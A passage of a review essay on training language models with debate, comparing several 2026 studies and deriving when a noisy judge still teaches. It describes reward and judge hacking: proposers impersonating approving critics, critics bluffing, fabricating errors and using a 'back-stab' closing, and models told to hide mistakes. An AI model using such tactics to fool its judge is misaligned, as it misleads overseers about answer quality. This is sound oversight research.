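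Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation. Debate reached a higher peak than the baseline, whereas slower learning alone should produce about the same peak, although a lower learning rate can sometimes raise it. Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers against critics saved slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Until about 40% of the way through, later proposers won more often against the same critic, and after that the trend became inconsistent. A proposer that was slowly learning to fool the judge should have kept winning more often, but the opponents came from checkpoints only 5% of the run apart, so a slow drift would be hard to detect.

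Kenton and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a baseline with the debate runs' learning rate and their smaller share of solutions in each batch. It would have used less compute than the debates because it needs no critic. Without it, we can't tell how much of the lasting accuracy comes from having an opponent. This uncertainty affects the finding they consider most important more than it affects the two-point gain.

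They did try two other ways of protecting the judge without an opponent. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps. Both did worse than the ordinary baseline, and preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. These failures suggest that giving the judge extra material isn't enough. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a different single-player method, which steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference and the reward tends to be more accurate. It stopped models from hacking the judge on mathematics tasks and performed better than the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Nobody has yet compared this method with debate on the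 same problems.

### Keeping the critic in check

The critic can also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards verbose arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins regardless of the answer, the proposer gets nearly the same low reward for right and wrong solutions, so it has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the players.

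Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The proposer's accuracy still held steady at that length. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a weaker judge. The good results also depended on tuning the word limit, and a developer would find it harder to notice that a limit was too loose on a task with no answer key.

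The critic's instructions mattered much less than its reward. By default, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and mentioning only errors that change the answer. In one run, they instead asked it for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Both critics conceded often early in training and rarely by the end, as their reward encouraged.

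Some of the resulting critiques were very good. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower bound for their sum from a condition that three real solutions must satisfy, then assumed that the sum could reach that bound. The critic pointed out in well under 100 words that no such numbers reach it, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. In another debate, the proposer gave a complete and correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solution's treatment of a special case was contradictory, but the judge reworked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

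In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is not a failure of the protocol, because they keep only the proposer's first response. They compare the critic to a lawyer whose job is to argue a case whether or not it is a good one. They admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, since it made many superficial appeals, in capital letters, for the judge to reject the solution. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) credit the study with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking relative to standard RLAIF, but still regard exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

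### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

If debate helps a judge that can't solve the problems, it should help more as the judge gets weaker. To test this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared the baseline, the usual two-turn debate, and a three-turn debate in which the proposer replies to the critique. The proposer receives the same reward for the rebuttal as for the opening solution, and the judge still rules on the original answer.

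The baseline hacked this judge very quickly. Two-turn debate did better, and three-turn debate did best, in both the judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been in two-turn debates. Preliminary runs with the standard judge found no benefit from a rebuttal.

The arguments were worse than this ranking suggests. In two-turn debates before the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, it responded with capital letters and accusations against the critic. Still, the judge now seemed to attend to the mathematics. In one debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a derivative, the proposer restated the calculation in its rebuttal, and the judge correctly accepted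 the answer.

The training schedule complicates this comparison too. The algorithm picks each turn equally often, so the opening solution receives the whole batch in the baseline, half of it in a two-turn debate and a third in a three-turn debate. The conditions that protected the judge best therefore trained the opening solution least. The rebuttal may well have helped, but slower learning could explain part of the ranking.

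This experiment also doesn't show what makes a judge easy to hack. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it oversees, but their weakened judge was both less capable in absolute terms and further behind the proposer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two explanations by training small models against several frozen judges on grade-school mathematics, without critics. Within each of three model families, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the correlation with a judge's lead over the model in training was weaker. But Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to formally separate the explanations, and almost none of the judges were weaker than the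 models they judged.

### Players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training incentives could overcome instructions to deceive. They told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer and to hide a subtle mistake in the reasoning. The proposer's reward still depended on the judge's verdict.

At first the proposer mostly followed the instruction to be wrong, and accuracy was very low. It made unexplained leaps, gave final answers that didn't follow from its work, and sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, and its peak accuracy came close to that of a proposer with normal instructions. This also happened in the baseline, so the improvement isn't specific to debate. As before, the critic raised peak accuracy and made the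 judge steadier.

In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The critic had to persuade the judge that right answers were wrong and wrong answers were right. It kept fabricating errors until the end of training, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with normal instructions. The critic may have kept lying because inventing a flaw in a right answer wins votes, which earns it reward, and also follows the instruction.

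Kenton and colleagues suggest that the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. This was probably true of contest mathematics with a fairly competent judge, but it might not be true where judges can hardly tell a right answer from a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that an instruction in a prompt is a mild form of misalignment. Training can teach a model to disregard an instruction that lowers its reward, but a model with a stable goal of its own might behave well only while someone is scoring it.

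### Why tricks spread more easily than mathematics

One of the study's more worrying findings comes from runs without debate. Kenton and colleagues repeated the baseline and RLVR runs on a random fifth of the training problems. Both learned their training problems faster than with the full set, but RLVR's validation accuracy was lower, a sign that the model had partly overfitted to those problems. The baseline's reward carried over to new problems much better, although its accuracy did not. Even with the full training set, the gap between training and validation reward was much larger for RLVR than for the baseline.

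Their explanation is that a judge tends to have the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model that learns to invent an approving critic can do so on any problem, but a technique for counting sequences helps only on some. If this is right, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could make a model's answers worse on many others, and high scores from the judge on new problems would not show that users will get accurate answers.

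The result also bears on the 45% figure. A training method that overfits its training problems may end up less accurate than it could have been, so the RLVR run is only an approximate ceiling. A better RLVR run would make debate's share of the gap smaller.

### Critics rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main runs. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. In one version, the critic classified each solution as right or wrong and was rewarded for being correct. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, it was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

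So the model could learn to recognise wrong answers but had trouble passing that knowledge on. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdict. The task is also harder than the critic's usual one because it includes defending right answers as well as attacking wrong ones. And because only the final answer counts, a judge that is shown a flaw in the reasoning must still decide whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem itself to do so. This removes some of the advantage of having a critic point to a single step.

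The result suggests one reason debate levelled off below RLVR, though Kenton and colleagues don't claim to have explained the plateau. If the critic can see an error but can't get the judge to act on it, the proposer keeps earning reward for that error, and its answers stop improving.

### From the proposer's answers to standalone answers

Every accuracy reported in the study is the proposer's. The paper's appendices contain only one ordinary prompt for the opening solution, and it includes a warning about an opponent called Bob. Kenton and colleagues report no test in which the trained model receives only a problem.

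The baseline model seems to have had the same prompt. Kenton and colleagues write that the proposer in a debate produces its solution "as in the baseline". The baseline solution to the letter problem echoes the prompt's demand for exceptionally legible and robust reasoning, and its imaginary critic is called Bob. Kenton and colleagues describe RLVR as the baseline with a different reward, so it probably used this prompt too. Since all three models appear to have received the warning, it can't by itself explain debate's two-point lead.

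However, the warning about an opponent was always true when the debate model trained and never true when the baseline model did, so the debate model had more reason to connect careful work with the mention of a critic. Training rewarded neither careful nor careless work without the warning. The runs with misleading instructions show that reward can override a prompt's wording, but Kenton and colleagues tested those models under the same prompts they had trained with.

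The debate-trained model would probably keep most of what it had learned about mathematics if the warning were removed, but it is unclear whether it would keep its lead over the baseline. That lead was only two points at the peak, and changing the prompt could easily affect one model's accuracy by about two points more than the other's. The much larger difference late in training is more likely to persist, because the baseline's accuracy had declined by then. But a developer could also avoid some of that decline by stopping earlier or training more slowly.

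Gemini's higher score may not mean that it learned to solve new problems. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others. Training can raise its average score just by making it give its most likely answer more consistently. Wang found this pattern in two models trained for 50 steps against the same judge. They gained 13 and 23 points when they answered with normal randomness. When they always chose the most likely next word, the changes were 0.4 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Early training on correct answers had the same effect, so the pattern isn't a sign of hacking. Wang's models were tiny, and Gemini may well have learned more than they did, but Kenton and colleagues don't report the comparison needed to check. Greater consistency also helps a user who asks only once, but it is weaker evidence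 than new ability that debate lets a model go on learning mathematics.

The study provides even less evidence about honesty. Kenton and colleagues scored only final answers, and a model can reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. Their case that debate improves a model's character is indirect. They argue that a model that is rewarded for tricks in training may develop a general willingness to cut corners, and that debate could prevent this by making the tricks fail. Impersonation disappeared from the proposer's solutions, which fits that argument, but they didn't test the trained models for deception in any other setting.

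The critic's training is a reason for doubt here. A developer can discard the critic's remarks, but the proposer and the critic share one set of weights, and half of the training in a two-turn debate rewarded successful attacks, including bluffs. Kenton and colleagues note that sharing weights might make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, and that separate weights would double the memory needed. They don't discuss whether habits learned as the critic could carry over to the answers the model gives alone.

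## A smaller reinforcement learning run in which answers improved while the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to at most 150 words to keep it from dominating. In a smaller experiment, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) allowed the critic several times that length. The critic learned to persuade the judge to reject correct answers, but the proposer's answers kept improving. Their post, *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, presents these results as preliminary evidence and makes no firm claim about which method is better.

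### Four kinds of training and two judges

Wells and colleagues want to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research. They expect such a system to submit its proposals without a debate, so their main measure was the quality of the opening proposal. They would have preferred to measure honesty, but accuracy on mathematics problems was easier to define and score.

The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or, in other runs, the same Qwen model as the debaters. The questions came from the two hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems. As in the Google DeepMind study, the comparison conditions were RLVR and a proposer judged without a critic, here called consultancy. Wells and colleagues tried two forms of debate:

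- In two-turn debate, the critic responds to the answer before the judge rules.
- In four-turn debate, the proposer then replies to the critic, and the critic makes a closing statement.

The researchers expected consultancy to do worst, because a weak judge's verdicts would be noisy and the proposer might learn to exploit the judge's biases. They expected RLVR to do best, because it rewards accuracy directly.

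Both debaters reasoned privately before their first turn. Each stretch of private reasoning and each visible turn was limited to 768 tokens, or a little over 500 words. At every training step, the model debated 64 questions eight times each. For each question, the algorithm subtracted the eight proposers' average reward from each proposer's reward, and did the same for the eight critics. It then made outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

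Accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, RLVR had the highest accuracy, consultancy the lowest, and both kinds of debate fell in between, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the curves were not clearly separated. That judge could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

### Criticism without content

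Wells and colleagues also tracked how often the judge's verdict matched the truth. In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge also got worse, but more slowly and less severely.

The transcripts show why the judge got worse. The critic had learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language. It repeatedly said that a solution was incomplete or that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof", whether or not the solution contained an error. In four-turn debates, it also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in the closing statement, after the proposer had used its only reply. Wells and colleagues call this the back-stab strategy.

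They attribute this behaviour to the debate rules, which give the critic no reason to admit that an answer is right and let it speak last in both kinds of debate. In the blog post on the Gemini experiments, Kenton and colleagues similarly attribute their critic's advantage to the fact that it sees the answer before arguing and can adapt its attack. In their three-turn debates, though, the proposer spoke last, and the extra turn helped a weakened judge. The value of an extra turn may therefore depend on which debater takes it.

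As possible fixes, Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is empty, and having both sides make their closing statements simultaneously. The penalty would require a ruling on which criticisms are empty, and a judge that is persuaded by empty criticism may get those rulings wrong too. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that subtler failures might replace each one they fix.

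### How a judge that rejects most correct answers can still teach

Wells and colleagues explain the continued improvement by noting that a proposer who will probably be rejected still does best by giving the best answer it can. Some invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose that eight of every ten answers to a question are right. After the critic has learned its harsh style, the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is

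0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

A right answer earns 0.30 on average, 0.04 above the overall average of 0.26, and a wrong answer earns 0.10, 0.16 below it. The algorithm subtracts the overall average from each reward, so training still makes right answers more likely even though their reward is low. The table compares this judge with three other invented ones.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Verdicts that are correct | Right answer's reward minus average | Wrong answer's reward minus average |
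|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 40% | 84% | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| After harsh criticism | 30% | 10% | 42% | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Equally harsh to all | 10% | 10% | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| Harsher to right answers | 10% | 15% | 25% | −0.01 | +0.04 |

The second judge is wrong more than half the time, yet training against it still improves the model's answers. The last two judges are right almost equally often, but the model learns nothing from one and learns to give wrong answers from the other.

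In general, let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

right answer's reward − average = (1 − a)(t − f)

wrong answer's reward − average = −a(t − f)

The direction of learning depends only on the sign of t − f, known as Youden's index, or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for a common training algorithm that also divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If p is the share of wrong answers, their simplest model gives

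dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where t is now training time, η is the learning rate and σ is that standard deviation. When J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. When J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

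The result also shows why reward hacking and improvement can occur together. Kenton and colleagues count a decline in the judge's MCC as reward hacking, and MCC always has the same sign as J. Between the first two rows of the table, MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.18. That is severe hacking by their definition, but J is still positive, so the reward still favours right answers.

Wells and colleagues plotted measurements that could be used to test this explanation. The proposer's accuracy, the share of correct verdicts and the share of right answers rejected together determine t − f at each step. Wells and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for hacking by periodically checking the judge on questions with known answers. Those checks should track the two acceptance rates separately, because the overall share of correct verdicts can't show whether the judge still favours right answers.

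### When the signal weakens, vanishes or reverses

Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", because reward errors that leave J positive slow learning without changing where it ends. But real training runs stop, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and, with a fixed probability for each question, reversed all of that question's rewards. Reversing 30% of the time, which gives a J of 0.4, lowered average reward by about two points. Reversing 40% of the time gives a J of 0.2, as in the harsh-criticism example, and the model then solved 75.6% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 81.4% without reversals.

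When the judge rejects nearly everything, the signal can almost disappear even if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose harsher criticism lowers the acceptance rate from 30% to 3% for right answers and from 10% to 1% for wrong ones. Right answers are still three times as likely to pass, but J falls from 0.20 to 0.02. If the judge gives each answer a single yes-or-no verdict, about 81% of groups of eight will contain no accepted answer, compared with 9% before. The proposer learns nothing from those groups, since all eight rewards are the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this point in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* However accurately a reward model ranks a model's outputs, learning is slow if the rewards it gives to likely outputs hardly differ.

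The signal disappears when the critic is equally persuasive against right and wrong answers. It reverses if the critic is more persuasive against right ones, which could happen if, for example, a careful correct solution gave it more steps to quibble with than a short, confident wrong one.

A positive J also doesn't guarantee that the proposer won't learn to trick the judge, because J averages over all wrong answers. Suppose again that the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, but one wrong answer in ten uses a bluff. The judge accepts the bluff 55% of the time and other wrong answers 5% of the time. The bluff earns 0.29 more than the average reward, while a right answer earns only 0.04 more. The bluff will then spread fastest during training, and as it becomes more common, the judge accepts more wrong answers and J falls. Rad and colleagues' basic model leaves this out because it assumes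 that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with real test suites that were too lenient. As the theory predicts for a positive J, training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed. But close to half of the reward that leaked through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable subset of tasks. An average can therefore look harmless even when the reward reinforces bad habits on particular problems.

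A critic that attacks everything might even help against bluffs, since it challenges them too, while in consultancy nobody does. This could partly explain why debate did better than consultancy with the weak judge, but Wells and colleagues did not test it.

### How much one run can show

The published curves come from one random seed and one dataset. Wells and colleagues say their other experiments were consistent with these curves, but they hadn't done a larger analysis. They estimate that a 100-step run cost about $250, so repeating the main comparison several times would have cost only a few thousand dollars.

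They also acknowledge that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. While choosing prompts, they ran debates without training and used an answer key to check how closely the proposer's reward followed its accuracy. This amounts to choosing prompts that make t − f large, so debate may have begun with a better signal for reasons unrelated to having an opponent.

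The debaters' instructions included a note about seeking the truth, and Wells and colleagues did not test debate without it. They think the effects of prompts and starting weights may fade with longer training, while the effects of the rules persist. If so, the critic's empty attacks are more likely to persist than debate's lead over consultancy. They also had no control run with an untrained critic, so they can't tell whether training the critic improved the proposer's answers.

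Some of the improvement in all the runs may have come from the models learning to finish within the short reasoning budget, not from getting better at mathematics. A model that runs out of tokens before finishing a solution will usually get the question wrong. Even a poor judge can recognise an unfinished solution, so a judge that cannot tell a sound argument from a flawed one could still train a model to finish in time. Comparing accuracy with and without the limit, before and after training, would show how much this mattered.

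The choice of model is another reason for caution. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work that found Qwen models can learn mathematics even from incorrect rewards, and a later paper that disputes this. A run with random rewards would show how much of the rise in accuracy did not depend on the judge. It would not account for the order of the curves with the Llama judge, but that order is weak evidence because each condition had only one seed.

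Wells and colleagues reported proposer accuracy, as the Google DeepMind study did, and did not report asking the trained model plain questions.

### Why the Google DeepMind run turned out differently

In both experiments, debate produced more accurate proposals than training against a weak judge alone. Debate also kept Kenton and colleagues' judge reliable for longer, but Wells and colleagues' judge got much worse.

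Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to saturation, meaning that a model already does so well on a dataset that it has little room to improve. They argue that Qwen had largely saturated MATH before training, both at solving the problems and at judging solutions, and that this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it with the 768-token limit. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, and their Gemini model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all the weights in training.

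Saturation could plausibly encourage unfounded criticism. If nearly every proposal is right, an honest critic has almost no errors to report and loses nearly every debate, so the critic mostly practices attacking correct work. Saturation also slows the proposer's learning. According to Rad and colleagues' formula, with J and the learning rate held fixed and σ ignored, the model improves more than 25 times more slowly on a question it answers correctly 95% of the time than on one it answers correctly half the time.

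But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic overwhelmed the judge on unsaturated problems when the critic had no word limit. A more capable judge wasn't enough to prevent the problem either, since the Qwen judge's verdicts were nearly perfect at first but it still came to reject more correct answers. The critic's freedom to write at length probably mattered too.

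After the critic gained an advantage, the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the Gemini runs without word limits but kept rising in the Qwen runs. In Rad and colleagues' model, a critic that wins regardless of the answer reduces J to zero, which stalls learning but doesn't reverse it. The collapse therefore suggests that the Gemini judge came to favour wrong answers, or that something other than the proposer's reward caused it, such as the critic's training on the weights they shared. Wells and colleagues' proposer may have kept improving because their judge never stopped favouring right answers, or because training ended before it did.

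## Best-of-N selection as a cheap substitute for training

Wells and colleagues left open whether training the critic had improved the proposer's answers. Researchers can study questions like this without training anything, by using best-of-N selection. A model produces N outputs, a judge or reward model scores them, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model in this method as a reranker of finished outputs, with the weights left unchanged.

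### How selection imitates training

On a single question, selection has much the same effect as reinforcement learning. A solution that the model writes once in 50 attempts will be its final answer much more often if the judge prefers it to the other 49. Selection also reproduces the harmful effect of training, because a larger N gives the model more chances to produce a wrong answer that the judge overrates.

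Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the two methods directly. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller ones and tracked the large one's score, which they treated as the true score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score roughly followed

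best-of-N: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

with α and β fitted separately for each method. A larger β means that the true score falls away sooner.

Best-of-N stays close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 2.9 for N = 50. Even for N = 60,000, which Gao and colleagues used to test their formula, the divergence is only about 10. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model because each update starts from the result of the last one. The two methods looked more similar when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the smaller reward model's score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true score.

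Theory supports using best-of-N as a substitute for training, at least for one model and a fixed reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-N selection approximates reinforcement learning with a limit on drift, and that it leads to reward hacking when N is large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that optimising a reward is much like picking the best of many random numbers using noisy comparisons. In their model, the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula closely fitted their experiments, both for best-of-N and for a method that raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Neither Aouad and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues studied two players optimising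 against each other, so the case for substitution is weaker for debate.

### Selecting persuasive speeches

Debate researchers first used selection on arguments for assigned answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the QuALITY reading questions. They sampled up to 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to predict the judge's preference, rated highest. Some debaters also revised their speeches in response to critiques. In a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models, those that won more often also made the judge more accurate when they debated copies of themselves. But with consultants, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

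Khan and colleagues concluded that optimising for persuasiveness could lead to more truthful models. But the best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was the underlying model, so much of the trend may reflect general ability rather than selection. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the debater model itself picked the most persuasive of four speeches. This raised its rating against other debaters but did not noticeably raise judge accuracy. The Google DeepMind team took this as a mildly negative sign for debate training. Both teams assigned debaters the answers to defend, so neither could measure whether selection made the debaters' own answers more accurate.

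### Selecting answers that survive criticism

A team at the research group Arcadia Alignment, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), applied selection to the proposer's opening answer. Their post, *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, describes a procedure for imitating the training of both sides:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions to a question.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution. In some experiments, the proposer also writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
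3. A weaker judge reads every combination and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
4. For each solution, best-of-m selection favours the critiques that leave it with the lowest scores. The expected score under this selection becomes the solution's value.
5. Best-of-n selection among the 50 solutions then favours those with the highest values. Proposer accuracy is the chance that the selected solution is correct.

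With rebuttals, the selection starts one step later in the debate, by favouring the rebuttals that most help the proposer.

Nobody has to draw new samples for each n and m, because a formula gives the result of the selection. Suppose a pool holds N items, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best, and the selection draws n of them at random with replacement. The chance that it returns the item of rank r is

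(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below r, in which case the item was never drawn. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses a more general version of this formula. In a pool of 50, the top item has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. With ten draws, the selected item has a 65% chance of being in the top five and a 0.1% chance of being in the bottom half.

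An invented example with three solutions and three critiques of each shows how the nested selection works. Solution A is right, solution B is wrong but polished, and solution C is wrong and clumsy. Only one of the three critiques of B exposes its error.

| Solution | Judge's score with no critique | Scores after each critique | Value, unoptimised critic | Value, best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
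| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| B (wrong, polished) | 0.85 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| C (wrong, clumsy) | 0.40 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Best-of-2 selection from three items picks the top-ranked one with probability 5/9, the middle one with probability 3/9 and the bottom one with probability 1/9. Without a critic, B ranks first and A, the correct solution, ranks second, so accuracy is 33%, the same as a random pick. Accuracy falls to 13% with best-of-5 selection, which picks B more often. With the unoptimised critic, A ranks first, and accuracy is 56% for best-of-2 and 87% for best-of-5.

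Optimising the critic lowers B's value from 0.55 to 0.39 but leaves the order of the solutions unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. A better critic helps only if it changes the order. If the two failed critiques had left B at 0.95, B's average would have been 0.67, just above A's, and B, the wrong solution, would have ranked first with the unoptimised critic. A best-of-2 critic would have lowered B's value to 0.48, so A would have ranked first again. Optimising the critic therefore matters most when good critiques are rare and bad ones barely lower the judge's confidence.

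Best-of-N selection is cheap only by some standards. Gould and colleagues estimate that the full set of critiques and rebuttals takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per question. Wells and colleagues paid about half that for a 100-step training run with a much smaller model. But selection works on leading commercial models, whose weights outside researchers can't update, and a single pool of samples is enough to compare many strengths of optimisation for each player.

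### What the critic and the rebuttal added

The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode off, and the main judge was the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Gould and colleagues used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that a computer can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about coloured grids). They kept only questions that Sonnet had solved in one to four of eight attempts, so that selection had room to improve its accuracy.

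Selecting solutions with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, however, stronger selection lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval, so judge hacking occurred without any training. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced judge hacking on both the programming problems and the proofs. More of the selected solutions were correct, although the judge approved fewer of them.

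Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where the proposer's win rate rose sharply. Gould and colleagues don't establish why. One plausible reason is that the judge has to predict whether a computer will accept a proof, and may struggle to tell a confident explanation of a faulty step from a sound explanation.

Critiques and rebuttals also add a lot of text, and a model might do as well by using that much text to think on its own. To check this, Gould and colleagues let Sonnet think before proposing, for up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. This raised accuracy in all three domains. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs.

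The general pattern held with other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and with two other judges. It also held on 30 more questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always. On the programming problems, Gould and colleagues let the Qwen judge reason step by step and sampled it eight times per debate. This improved selection without a critic but changed little else. So the benefit of a critic doesn't seem to depend on one pair of models, although every test used few questions and nobody tried other instructions for the debaters.

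### No clear gain from a stronger critic

Gould and colleagues also tested whether the critic needs to be optimised, and found that replacing the unoptimised critic with a best-of-10 critic made almost no difference to proposer accuracy in any domain. Optimising the rebuttals made little difference either. On programming problems with rebuttals, a stronger critic appeared to help slightly, but the 95% confidence intervals were too wide to tell this from chance.

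The intervals are wide partly because of the method. An unoptimised critic's effect is an average over 50 critiques, but a best-of-10 critic's effect depends mostly on the top few. Stronger selection therefore makes the estimate noisier, though it might also make the effect larger. Gould and colleagues say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

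The average seems to combine real gains on some questions with real losses on others. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic improved the selection, mainly because it more often found an input that would make a wrong program fail. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic made the selection worse.

One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks. The program had to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the problem's sample case. A weak critique tried several small cases without finding a failure, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. A stronger critique claimed that, for a star with two arms of length one, the right answer was 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge lowered the score to zero.

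The formula is indeed wrong for that star, but the right answer is 5. One step reaches the first tip, one returns to the centre, and reaching the other tip takes three more on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but the calculation that persuaded it was wrong. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge favours those that state a definite number, whether or not the number is correct, so it could also lead the judge to reject a right answer.

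The critic was also handicapped because its instructions forbade it to concede and, with reasoning switched off, it couldn't test an objection before making it. Critiques often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic. A critic with a private scratchpad, as in both of the reinforcement learning studies, might gain more from optimisation.

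### Averaging over critiques

A follow-up comment posted with the study offers an explanation for the null result. Extra critiques can improve the selection in two ways: averaging over many of them gives a more reliable score for each solution, and picking the strongest makes the test harsher. The follow-up compared both uses of the same critiques and found a large benefit from averaging but almost none from picking the strongest, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

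In Gould and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the static, "unoptimised" critic is the average effect of 50 critiques. Much of its benefit may therefore come from the judge considering each solution many times, prompted by different objections. The content of the critiques probably matters too, since averaging in this way beat ordinary consensus methods by about 20 points, according to the comment. But an opponent that searches for the single most damaging objection seems to contribute little.

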